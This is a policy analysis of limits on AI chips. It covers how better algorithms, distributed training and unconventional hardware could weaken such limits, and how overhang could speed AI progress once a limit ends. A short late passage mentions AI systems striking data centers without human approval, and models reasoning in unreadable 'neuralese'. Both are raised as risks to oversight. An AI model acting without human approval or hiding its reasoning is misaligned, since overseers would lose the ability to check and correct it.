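| Current rate of algorithmic progress | Comparisons of models, and modeling | Disputed, from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Effect of experiment compute on research effort | Interviews and surveys of researchers | Judgment |
| Effect of extra labor on research effort | AI Futures Project's estimates | Judgment |
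| Capability needed for an automated coder | Trends in task length, coding speed and revenue | Judgment |
| Response of researchers to scarce chips | Arguments by analogy | Judgment |

The estimated slowdown depends mainly on judgments about how research works. The measured inputs mostly cover how much compute exists and what larger training runs achieve. The AI Futures Project itself lists the effect of limiting large experiments among the questions it wants others to study.

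Labs could answer part of that question from their own records. These should show how much compute each experiment used, including failed ones, and which results went into a finished model. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to learn how much compute their papers leave out. A government considering a chip limit could require the leading labs to report those figures confidentially before deciding how strict the limit should be.

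## If new AI methods need less compute or different chips

A chip limit slows dangerous AI only while such AI needs many of the chips the limit covers. Researchers could weaken the limit by finding methods that need less compute, and engineers could get around it by running AI on hardware that the law doesn't count as an AI chip.

### Three ways a method can improve

The effect of a better method depends on how it changes the scaling law, the fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its compute grows. A common form is:

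L = E + A × C^(−α)

- L is the model's error when it predicts text.
- C is the training compute.
- E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A is a constant that sets the size of the rest of the error at a given C.
- α is the exponent. The larger it is, the faster the reducible error, L − E, falls as compute grows.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) put the irreducible error, E, at 1.9 and measured an exponent of 0.093 for small language models. At that exponent, ten times more compute cuts the reducible error by about 19 percent. Earlier studies using other data found exponents between 0.092 and 0.154.

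Cutting compute 100-fold multiplies a model's reducible error by 100^α, where α is the scaling exponent. The error grows by a factor of 1.26 if α is 0.05 and 1.58 if α is 0.10. Error is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so these figures don't measure how much less dangerous the model would be.

Some improvements save the same fraction of compute at every scale. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach any given level of error, a lab can match its earlier results with half the chips, so a fixed limit on chips loses some of its effect.

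Other improvements raise the exponent, which makes the curve steeper. Adding or losing chips then affects performance more, so a limit holds labs further below what they could otherwise achieve. Even so, labs may need fewer chips than before to reach a given ability. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one 0.10, with the same irreducible error and equal performance at 10²² FLOP. With 10²⁶ FLOP, the new method does as well as the old one would with 10³⁰. If a limit then cuts a lab's compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the lab loses that gain but still does as well as it did with the old method and 10²⁶ FLOP.

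A method that reached a dangerous ability with very little compute would defeat the limit altogether, because developers could use chips that nobody counts.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Much of the past gain in efficiency seems to have come from steeper curves. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They swapped the newer components of a small transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Their benefits overlapped, so all the tested improvements together cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate results would give 21.7.

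The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. They estimate that a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, whose benefit also grows with scale, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and that everything else they counted cut it by 2.6. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain.

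At small scales, such as 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from better algorithms over the whole period may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. Developers with modest hardware therefore gained much less from better algorithms than the leading labs did.

Researchers may also need large experiments to discover such methods, because an idea that looks useless in a small test can far outperform the alternatives in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

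Epoch AI points out that their extrapolation reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A better-tuned LSTM might also have closed part of the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort on tuning transformers. The work also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a small model that almost never solves a problem gives the training process no successes to reinforce. It acknowledges that nobody has conclusive evidence.

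Newer experiments support the idea that design can change the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues enlarged a network during training, in some versions by passing data through the same layers more times. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of standard tests while using about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage grew with scale. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that redesigning a recommendation system made the exponent for training compute two to three times as large.

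Forethought used measurements by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate how fixed compute would affect efficiency gains. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute kept growing, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the gain came from the transformer.

If most progress depends on growing compute, the case for a chip limit is stronger, because governments have less reason to add a ban on algorithm research. That dependence would also be a problem for Plan A, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while trying to steer companies away from new algorithms. Larger runs would make the advantages of scale-dependent methods easier to see. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

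The same evidence also makes the future harder to predict. Researchers may find different methods at different amounts of compute, and they have had much less time to explore what works at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10¹⁸. Even if chip production stopped now, the leading labs could keep exploring at the scale they have already reached.

### How quickly better methods could cancel a limit

A simple formula gives the time that better methods would need to make up for a loss of compute. Suppose a limit cuts compute by a factor K, and methods become g times as efficient each year. After t years, the efficiency gain is g^t. It cancels the cut when g^t = K, so:

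t = ln K / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-fold cut, ln K is about 4.6. If efficiency triples each year, ln g is about 1.1 and the delay is 4.2 years. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold each year, the delay is 11.4 years.

The answer depends heavily on how much training efficiency improves each year, and estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate covers all stages of training and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

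*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with efficiency improving 1.57-fold a year in training runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data alone brought a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The experiment was too small to capture many gains that depend on scale, and it left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

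Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives a similarly low estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that the core learning methods, apart from the transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods, and 2.5 from better use of the chips. An online reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that his estimate is too low, crediting Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's parameters, with a twofold gain by itself.

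At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by comparing the most compute-efficient models released between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on it objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result. Their developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily look far more efficient.

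| Basis of the rate | Yearly gain | 10-fold cut made good in | 100-fold cut made good in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods only | 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |
| Small runs, methods and data together | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Past methods at fixed compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Common estimate for pretraining | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
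| Catching up with earlier models | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months | 13 to 20 months |

The catch-up rates are a poor guide to what would happen under a worldwide limit, because the leading labs would have no stronger models to copy. The lower rates are more relevant to those labs, although most are based on small models.

The formula assumes that research continues at the same pace after the cut. If scarce chips halved the rate of doublings, every delay in the table would be twice as long. The formula also assumes steady progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found long periods of small improvements and one very large jump. Another jump as big as the transformer could cancel a 100-fold cut almost at once, but without one the delay might last decades.

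The formula also works for a halt in chip production, which leaves labs with the compute they have. The halt delays a dangerous ability longer when algorithms improve more slowly. Suppose the ability needs 100 times as much effective compute as labs use today, and training compute would otherwise triple each year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, labs reach the ability in 4.2 years with the halt and 2.1 years without it. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, they reach it in 11.4 years with the halt and 3.1 years without it.

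To hold AI at a fixed ability for longer, governments would have to keep reducing compute. If efficiency tripled each year, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would have to shrink to about 17 million after one year and fewer than 2 million after three. A production limit alone can't do this, because chips don't wear out that fast.

### The new results on matrix multiplication

In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying very large matrices (tables of numbers). Most of the calculations AI chips do are part of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the new method needs about n^2.25 operations, and OpenAI proved in November that no method can have a lower exponent.

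For matrices with 16,384 rows, n³ is about 1,450 times as large as n^2.25, but training wouldn't necessarily take 1,450 times less compute. An exponent shows how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out a constant factor, which can be enormous. If the new method's constant were a million times the ordinary method's, the new method would save work only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, far larger than those in a language model.

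In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of about 2.81, but AI developers still mostly use the ordinary method. Strassen's method needs extra additions and data movement, and it loses accuracy with the low-precision numbers that AI chips use. The chips' circuits also suit the ordinary method.

Inference would benefit less, because a model that answers one user at a time mostly multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, which already takes only n² multiplications for an n × n matrix. The 2026 results don't change how much compute AI needs in practice unless engineers find a version that works well on matrices of ordinary size. That version's advantage would grow with the size of the matrices, so developers of the largest models would benefit most.

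### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes's main argument is about a kind of AI that would need little compute from the start. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that this kind of AI will become superintelligent and that language models never will, however much compute developers use.

Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to run roughly one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome. With almost no change to that design, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which their ancestors had evolved to do. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found.

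In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates the hardware a human-level AI would need from the number of signals that pass through the brain's synapses. He puts that number at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. He guesses that one such card could run a human-level AI at human speed and also train it from scratch.

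If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organizations could build superintelligence once the method was known. He thinks that knowing where every giant data center is would then help governments only slightly. He also expects little warning. The method might look irrelevant until zero to two years before superintelligence, and a small team might finish the remaining research in less than a year or two.

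Others disagree about the hardware. A commenter on his estimate objected that most connections in the brain are silent at any moment, and that GPUs handle such sparse signals differently from neurons. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* calculates that a human brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years and predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4. It adds that the brain reads and writes its memory about as often as it calculates, whereas GPUs read and write memory 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than they calculate.

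This disagreement matters little for a production limit. Even 10²⁵ FLOP is only a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 1,000 H100s would perform that much computation in about four months, and 16 H100s, the threshold in MIRI's treaty, would perform 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. If a method reached human ability within this range, halting production of new chips would not stop it. Only strict rules on small clusters or on research itself might delay it.

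The more important question is whether anyone will find such a method soon. One objection is that a much better method would be so profitable that someone should have found it already. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on since 1859 and which was then unproved despite a $1 million prize. AI helped prove it in November 2026. The proof supports his point that people can miss an answer for a long time, and also suggests that AI may shorten the search.

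The history of language models gives some reason to doubt that the next breakthrough will run on modest hardware. The transformer was the largest advance that Gundlach and colleagues found, and it made big clusters more valuable. But this is a single case from one family of methods. Byrnes accepts much of their evidence, but he thinks researchers quickly came close to the best efficiency that transformers allow. If the same happened with a brain-like approach, it could become efficient soon after it began to work.

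In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach to AI within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford large enough experiments. If that is why nobody has found a better approach, expensive chips might delay its discovery a little, but researchers could still use gaming graphics cards.

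Byrnes's scenario is speculative, because no brain-like program has come close to what language models can do. It matters more the longer a chip limit has to last. If the chance of such a discovery were an illustrative 3 percent a year, it would be 26 percent over ten years and 46 percent over twenty.

### Hardware outside the legal definition

A chip limit also needs a legal definition of an advanced AI chip. The usual definition sets a threshold for the performance score that US export rules use. The table shows how developers might avoid a limit based on this score alone.

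| Route | How the definition would miss it | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More computation during inference | Laptops and phones score below the threshold | Limits on publishing powerful models |
| Training across many sites | Each site can hold few chips, even if each chip counts | Treating linked chips as one cluster |
| Training on consumer devices | Each device scores far too low | Quotas, or consumer chips redesigned to prevent training |
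| Ordinary processors | Many have a low score and a general purpose | Inspection of large computing sites of every kind |
| Neuromorphic chips | They have no standard count of operations | Tests of performance on AI tasks |
| Optical chips | Their signals may have no fixed number of bits | The same tests, plus inspection of older factories |

#### Inference on ordinary devices

Models that reason at length before answering perform better with the same training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer then takes more compute. A production limit covers this extra compute when it runs on AI chips in data centers, but not when someone runs a published model on a laptop.

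*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), an essay from Stanford's Hazy Research group, argues that the United States should use the millions of laptops and other local devices whose AI circuits mostly sit idle. Under a chip limit, this would free data centers for other work. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so moving all its inference to local devices would at most double its compute for research and training. If efficiency triples each year, that doubling would equal less than eight months of progress.

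Reinforcement learning offers a larger saving in AI chips, because most of the work is inference, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem. *RL Post-Training on Macs*, by Pluralis, a company that develops decentralized training, describes running these attempts on Macs that were not directly linked to each other, while a data-center GPU updated the model. Pluralis notes that the attempts often take more than 90 percent of the training time. If time is a fair measure of compute, a developer could do such training with about a tenth of the AI chips. The Macs still need enough memory to hold the model and must regularly receive its updated parameters, which is much harder with a frontier model.

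#### Training over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer uses several data centers, from decentralized training, in which many contributors in different places pool their chips. A single developer with several large sites is easier to find than a loose group whose members each own a few chips.

The INTELLECT-2 project used computers around the world for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. Writing about the project, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) observed that much AI policy assumes only a few organizations can gather enough compute for powerful AI. If decentralized training improves, federations of smaller groups might gather enough too.

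A production limit still restricts decentralized groups because it reduces the total number of AI chips they can buy. Rules that apply only above a certain size per site are easier to avoid. The largest successful decentralized run was about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. A thousandth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range for the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years. If a method as efficient as the brain existed, decentralized groups would already have enough compute to use it.

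#### Phones, computers and ordinary processors

*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) proposes training large models on some of the world's billions of mostly idle small devices. Plan A estimates that a frontier run would need 5 to 10 percent of all phones and computers, which suggests that nobody could do this secretly today.

A 100-fold efficiency gain from better methods would reduce the share of devices needed for a model with today's abilities to 0.05 to 0.1 percent, or 500,000 to a million out of every billion. If efficiency tripled every year, this would take 4.2 years. A government or a large software company could perhaps enlist that many machines without most owners noticing. But a more capable model would still need a larger share, and scattered phones would gain less if methods improved mostly for tightly connected clusters.

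The number of devices will also grow. Astral Codex Ten projects that the computing power of consumer hardware will double in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, which would halve the necessary share. That growth is slow compared with even modest improvements in algorithms.

Ordinary server processors, which run websites and databases, are another substitute. Many now include small matrix circuits. A processor that performs 50 trillion 16-bit operations per second would score 800 under US export rules, far below the threshold of 4,800 that now applies to chips for China. Twenty of them would match an H100's rated speed, though they would cost more, use more power and exchange data more slowly. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then control the computers that most businesses use.

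#### Neuromorphic and optical chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons. Their circuits exchange brief pulses and compute mostly when a pulse arrives, so a network uses little energy when most of its connections are inactive. These chips could suit a brain-like method better than GPUs do. Optical chips use light to multiply and add numbers, which can save energy if the chip doesn't have to convert them between light and electronic signals too often. No frontier model is known to have been trained on either type.

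A score based on operations and bits is difficult to apply to chips that compute with pulses or light. A regulator would have to decide whether one pulse counts as an operation, and an optical signal can vary continuously instead of representing a fixed number of bits. Testing how fast a chip can train or run standard models would cover more designs, but a chip built for an unfamiliar method might do badly on the test and still be dangerous.

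Optical and neuromorphic chips could also be harder to count at the factory. Optical components are much larger than modern transistors, so older plants can make many of them. Older plants can also make some neuromorphic designs. Inspectors who watched only TSMC's most advanced plants and buyers of EUV machines could miss both.

Specialized chips have a commercial disadvantage. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how much of a computer should consist of specialized circuits. In the model, as more of the work benefits from extra compute, these circuits need a larger efficiency advantage to be worth including. General-purpose AI chips also keep improving and can adapt to new methods, so a rival has to outperform future versions as well as current ones. A chip limit would reduce this disadvantage. If Nvidia couldn't sell faster GPUs, investors would have more reason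 to fund designs that the law didn't cover.

### Whether scarcity would produce better methods

Scarce chips would make efficiency gains more valuable, and labs would probably assign more people to finding them. DeepSeek, the usual example, trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU hours, whereas Meta used about 31 million on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale. Such methods can save compute, but a company with only a few small machines might not have recognized their value.

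Scarcity may therefore affect the kind of progress more than its overall speed. Labs would have more reason to look for methods that help at small scales and less ability to find those that need large tests. They would also work more on data. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection matters most for small models, because large ones can absorb more low-quality data. If a chip limit kept models smaller, selection would stay useful for longer. However, the supply of public text is limited, and generating synthetic data takes chips.

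AI could speed up this work. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could try different datasets and measure the results. Each trial still uses compute, but many could be small.

A chip limit might also send money and talent toward entirely different kinds of AI. Byrnes says that researchers who want to replace language models already present their work as safer, more controllable or easier to understand, and he worries that campaigns against language models help them. A limit that made large models expensive could help them too, since the researchers he considers most dangerous run small experiments and publish their results freely.

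Governments could watch for such methods without banning the research. Each year, they could have independent teams measure the least compute needed to reach a fixed set of abilities, on ordinary hardware as well as AI chips. If that amount fell steadily, they could see how quickly the limit was becoming less effective. Byrnes would expect such a test to give little warning of a brain-like method, which might do badly on every measure until shortly before it became dangerous.

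## What happens when the limits end

A limit on AI might end because governments judge that lifting it is safe, or it might end suddenly because one of them breaks the agreement. Either way, developers could then use whatever the limit had kept from them. This unused stock is called an overhang, and the larger it is, the further AI could jump when the limit ends.

### Unused chips and unused methods

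A hardware overhang is a situation in which enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software, according to *Hardware overhang* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Many copies of the software could then start work almost as soon as the first.

A training pause builds this kind of overhang because factories keep making chips and designers keep improving them. If the world's stock of compute tripled each year, as it did in 2025, a three-year pause would end with 27 times as much as it began with.

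An algorithmic overhang consists of methods that researchers have found but developers can't yet use fully. A chip limit creates one because research continues while chips are scarce. If efficiency tripled each year, methods would be 243 times as efficient after five years. If scarcity halved the rate at which efficiency doubles, they would be about 16 times as efficient. The gain could be even smaller, because in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute.

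If the law restricts only chips, labs would use much of that gain during the limit by applying each new method immediately to the chips they have, so AI would keep improving. The overhang would then consist of methods that help only on larger clusters than anyone has. A rule that also caps training runs, as MIRI's treaty does, would leave more methods unused, which is one reason to restrict research as well.

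There may be many ways left to discover of making AI software more efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, estimates that once AI can automate AI research, software efficiency could improve by a million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold before reaching its limits. A long chip limit could therefore end with AI much closer to superintelligence than when the limit began, even if the number of chips had not grown.

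### Whether chips would pile up during a training pause

Opponents of a pause often cite hardware overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used overhang in 2023 as a reason to develop AI quickly and then rushed to build far more hardware. It adds that rapid development can produce an overhang too. If training a model takes more chips than running it, the training cluster can run many copies as soon as training ends.

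*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post written in August 2023, argues that a pause would also slow the supply of chips. Chipmakers would expect fewer orders from AI labs, so they would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. It cites the chip shortage of that time as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom.

One commenter replied that Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was about four times as good at inference as its predecessor, so three more generations during a three-year pause would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute for the same money. If algorithms improved as much, the same budget would pay for a training run 4,096 times as large. If labs also doubled their spending each year, the first run after the pause would be about 32,000 times as large.

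The hardware figure is much too high. The price of a given amount of AI chip performance has been falling about 30 percent a year, so the same money would buy about 3 times as much after three years. Threefold yearly gains from algorithms would multiply that by 27, and the commenter's growth in spending would multiply it by 8, for a total jump of about 650-fold. That is still very large, but much of the growth would have happened gradually over the three years without a pause.

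The two also disagreed about how many orders Nvidia would lose. The commenter pointed out that people would still buy chips for games, robots and inference. Another participant thought that pausing only the largest training runs would leave 90 percent of the overhang problem. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which supports them. But investors who expected a pause to last might still finance fewer data centers.

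The post concedes that a sharp jump after a restriction ends would be less surprising if the restriction had held back only hardware production while everything else continued at the same speed. A limit on chip production does roughly that. But chips take time to make, which is why one commenter favored a limit on chip factories. If governments delayed a large factory by five years, its owners could not make up the lost time the way software developers can.

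### Rebounds in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhang and found no good example. A clear case would show steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the old trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the pause.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but the engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stalled again.

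Other candidates fit less well. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three design changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. The US Navy between the world wars came up as another possible partial case in the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, but no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

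AI Impacts suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Bans also drive away investors and, more slowly, skilled people, who take longer than investors to return. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too.

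A reader of AI Impacts objected that many technologies advance through research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The study's explanation also fits ordinary regulation better than an agreement between rivals. If the United States and China abandoned a treaty in a crisis, both might drop every restriction at once and spend heavily to get ahead.

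The study mainly concerns technologies whose inputs kept improving during a pause, so it doesn't directly test a chip limit. But the land speed record suggests that the speed of progress after a limit ends depends partly on whether the restricted input already exists. Car builders advanced quickly once they could buy engines that others had already developed. AI developers could do the same with chips that owners had stored or governments had switched off, but not with chips that nobody had made.

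### Davidson's criticism of Plan A

Plan A would build a hardware overhang on purpose, because it restrains software while compute keeps growing. In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought compared the extra chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city to help its people study a fire outside the gates. He calculated how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed:

1. From 2030 to the start of 2033, compute grows about fivefold a year, or roughly 100-fold in total.
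2. By 2040, after one more year at that rate and six slower years, it grows by roughly another 100-fold.
3. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster.
4. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so a collapse in 2033 makes the explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times faster.
5. A 10,000-fold increase is four such steps, so a collapse in 2040 makes it 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

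An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Plan A would create an algorithmic overhang as well. The countries in the deal would ban some published algorithms as too dangerous, and a country that broke the deal could use them all immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute for a rapid intelligence explosion, and a government that suspected a rival of starting one would be tempted to start first.

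Davidson thinks how serious the problem is depends on how much danger there would be without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, where he guessed that ten times as much compute would make AI research only about three times faster. The table compares his guess with Davidson's figure and with the AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research sixfold, applied here in reverse as a sixfold speedup from ten times as much compute.

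| Effect of ten times more compute | A one-year explosion after a collapse in 2033 | After a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times faster | 10 days | 7 hours |

The times for 2040 are hard to take literally because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips can't remove every delay. Kokotajlo accepts that the speed-up would be dangerous, saying that the process was already fast enough and that a version ten times faster was even scarier.

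Kokotajlo's main answer is that the extra chips would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. The United States and China would both have switches that could destroy the new data centers. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. The owners would probably destroy their chips before that happened. Both countries would be left with about as much compute as they had before the deal. Kokotajlo argues that frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centers, which could start a world war.

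Davidson had three doubts about this plan before the interview. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models and methods elsewhere. The violator might also disable the switches and defend its data centers. And the other government might not dare to act.

He considers the last problem the most worrying. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when neither side attacks, but this plan requires a government to destroy its rival's data centers knowing that it will lose its own. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the violator could quickly build more chips. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because the destruction would leave it further behind the United States. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Only chips in protected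 storage would survive, and the United States would own 80 percent of those and China 8 percent.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centers without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's computing capacity before anyone could intervene.

### The same test for a chip limit

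Davidson leans toward the opposite approach of improving software slowly while building no new chips or factories. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that a version of the plan that mainly limits compute would address his concern and be easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect in a world full of new chips.

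The table estimates the rise in compute after different chip limits end. It starts with 50 million H100-equivalents and assumes that a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year during a halt, and that factories that still exist restart at the 2026 rate of 33 million a year.

| Limit that ends | Immediate rise in compute | Rise after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year halt to production | None | 3-fold |
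| Ten-year halt to production | None | 7-fold |
| Removal of 90 percent of chips, with factories kept | None | 8-fold |
| Removal of 90 percent of chips, with factories dismantled | None | Little or none |
| Remote switch-off of 99 percent of chips | 100-fold | 100-fold or more |

In the first year after a five-year halt, compute would grow about as fast as it did in 2025. By Davidson's arithmetic, that would make an intelligence explosion about twice as fast, compared with 25 times as fast if Plan A collapsed in 2033 with its chips intact. Vitalik Buterin's switch is the exception among chip limits, because ending it would turn existing chips back on. If it had turned off 99 percent of compute, resuming the weekly signatures would multiply available compute by 100, as much as three years of growth under Plan A.

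Restarting production would probably take longer than the table assumes, because chipmakers would have lost staff and suppliers. If governments had dismantled the factories, as David Krueger proposes, rebuilding them would take years.

Algorithms can keep improving without new chips. After the five-year halt, about 16 million H100-equivalents would remain. If algorithms had become 243 times as efficient by then, effective compute would be about 80 times as high as at the start. If efficiency had doubled only half as often, effective compute would still be 5 times as high. A government that left the agreement could move chips from inference to research on the same day and drop any safety rules. It would start with little unused compute, but AI might already be close to superintelligence.

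Better methods would also help covert projects. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan justified expanding compute and restraining algorithms on the grounds that methods spread to secret projects and chips don't. Davidson suggests tighter security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed for hardware that covert projects lack. But each requires governments or labs to control research or its results, which a pure chip limit is meant to avoid.

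He also thinks AI that improves through more compute is probably safer than AI that improves through better software. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text. A chip limit could push them toward smaller models that are harder to check because they reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read.

### Lifting a limit in steps

Governments could reduce the risk of a jump by lifting a chip limit gradually. For example, they could let the world's compute double each year, allowing each increase only if the latest AI systems had passed agreed safety tests. Compute would then take nearly seven years to grow 100-fold, and governments could halt the increases at any point.

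The schedule would have to account for better algorithms. If compute doubled each year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, effective compute, the product of the two, would grow sixfold. To limit that growth to a doubling, governments would have to shrink the stock of chips by a third each year. A schedule based only on the number of chips could therefore allow rapid AI progress even if it looked cautious.

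Production quotas are easy to lift gradually because governments can raise them by any amount. Buterin's switch is harder to lift gradually because the same signatures turn on every chip. The three bodies could perhaps sign for only one week in ten, which would cut average compute by 90 percent, but all the chips would still run at full power during that week.

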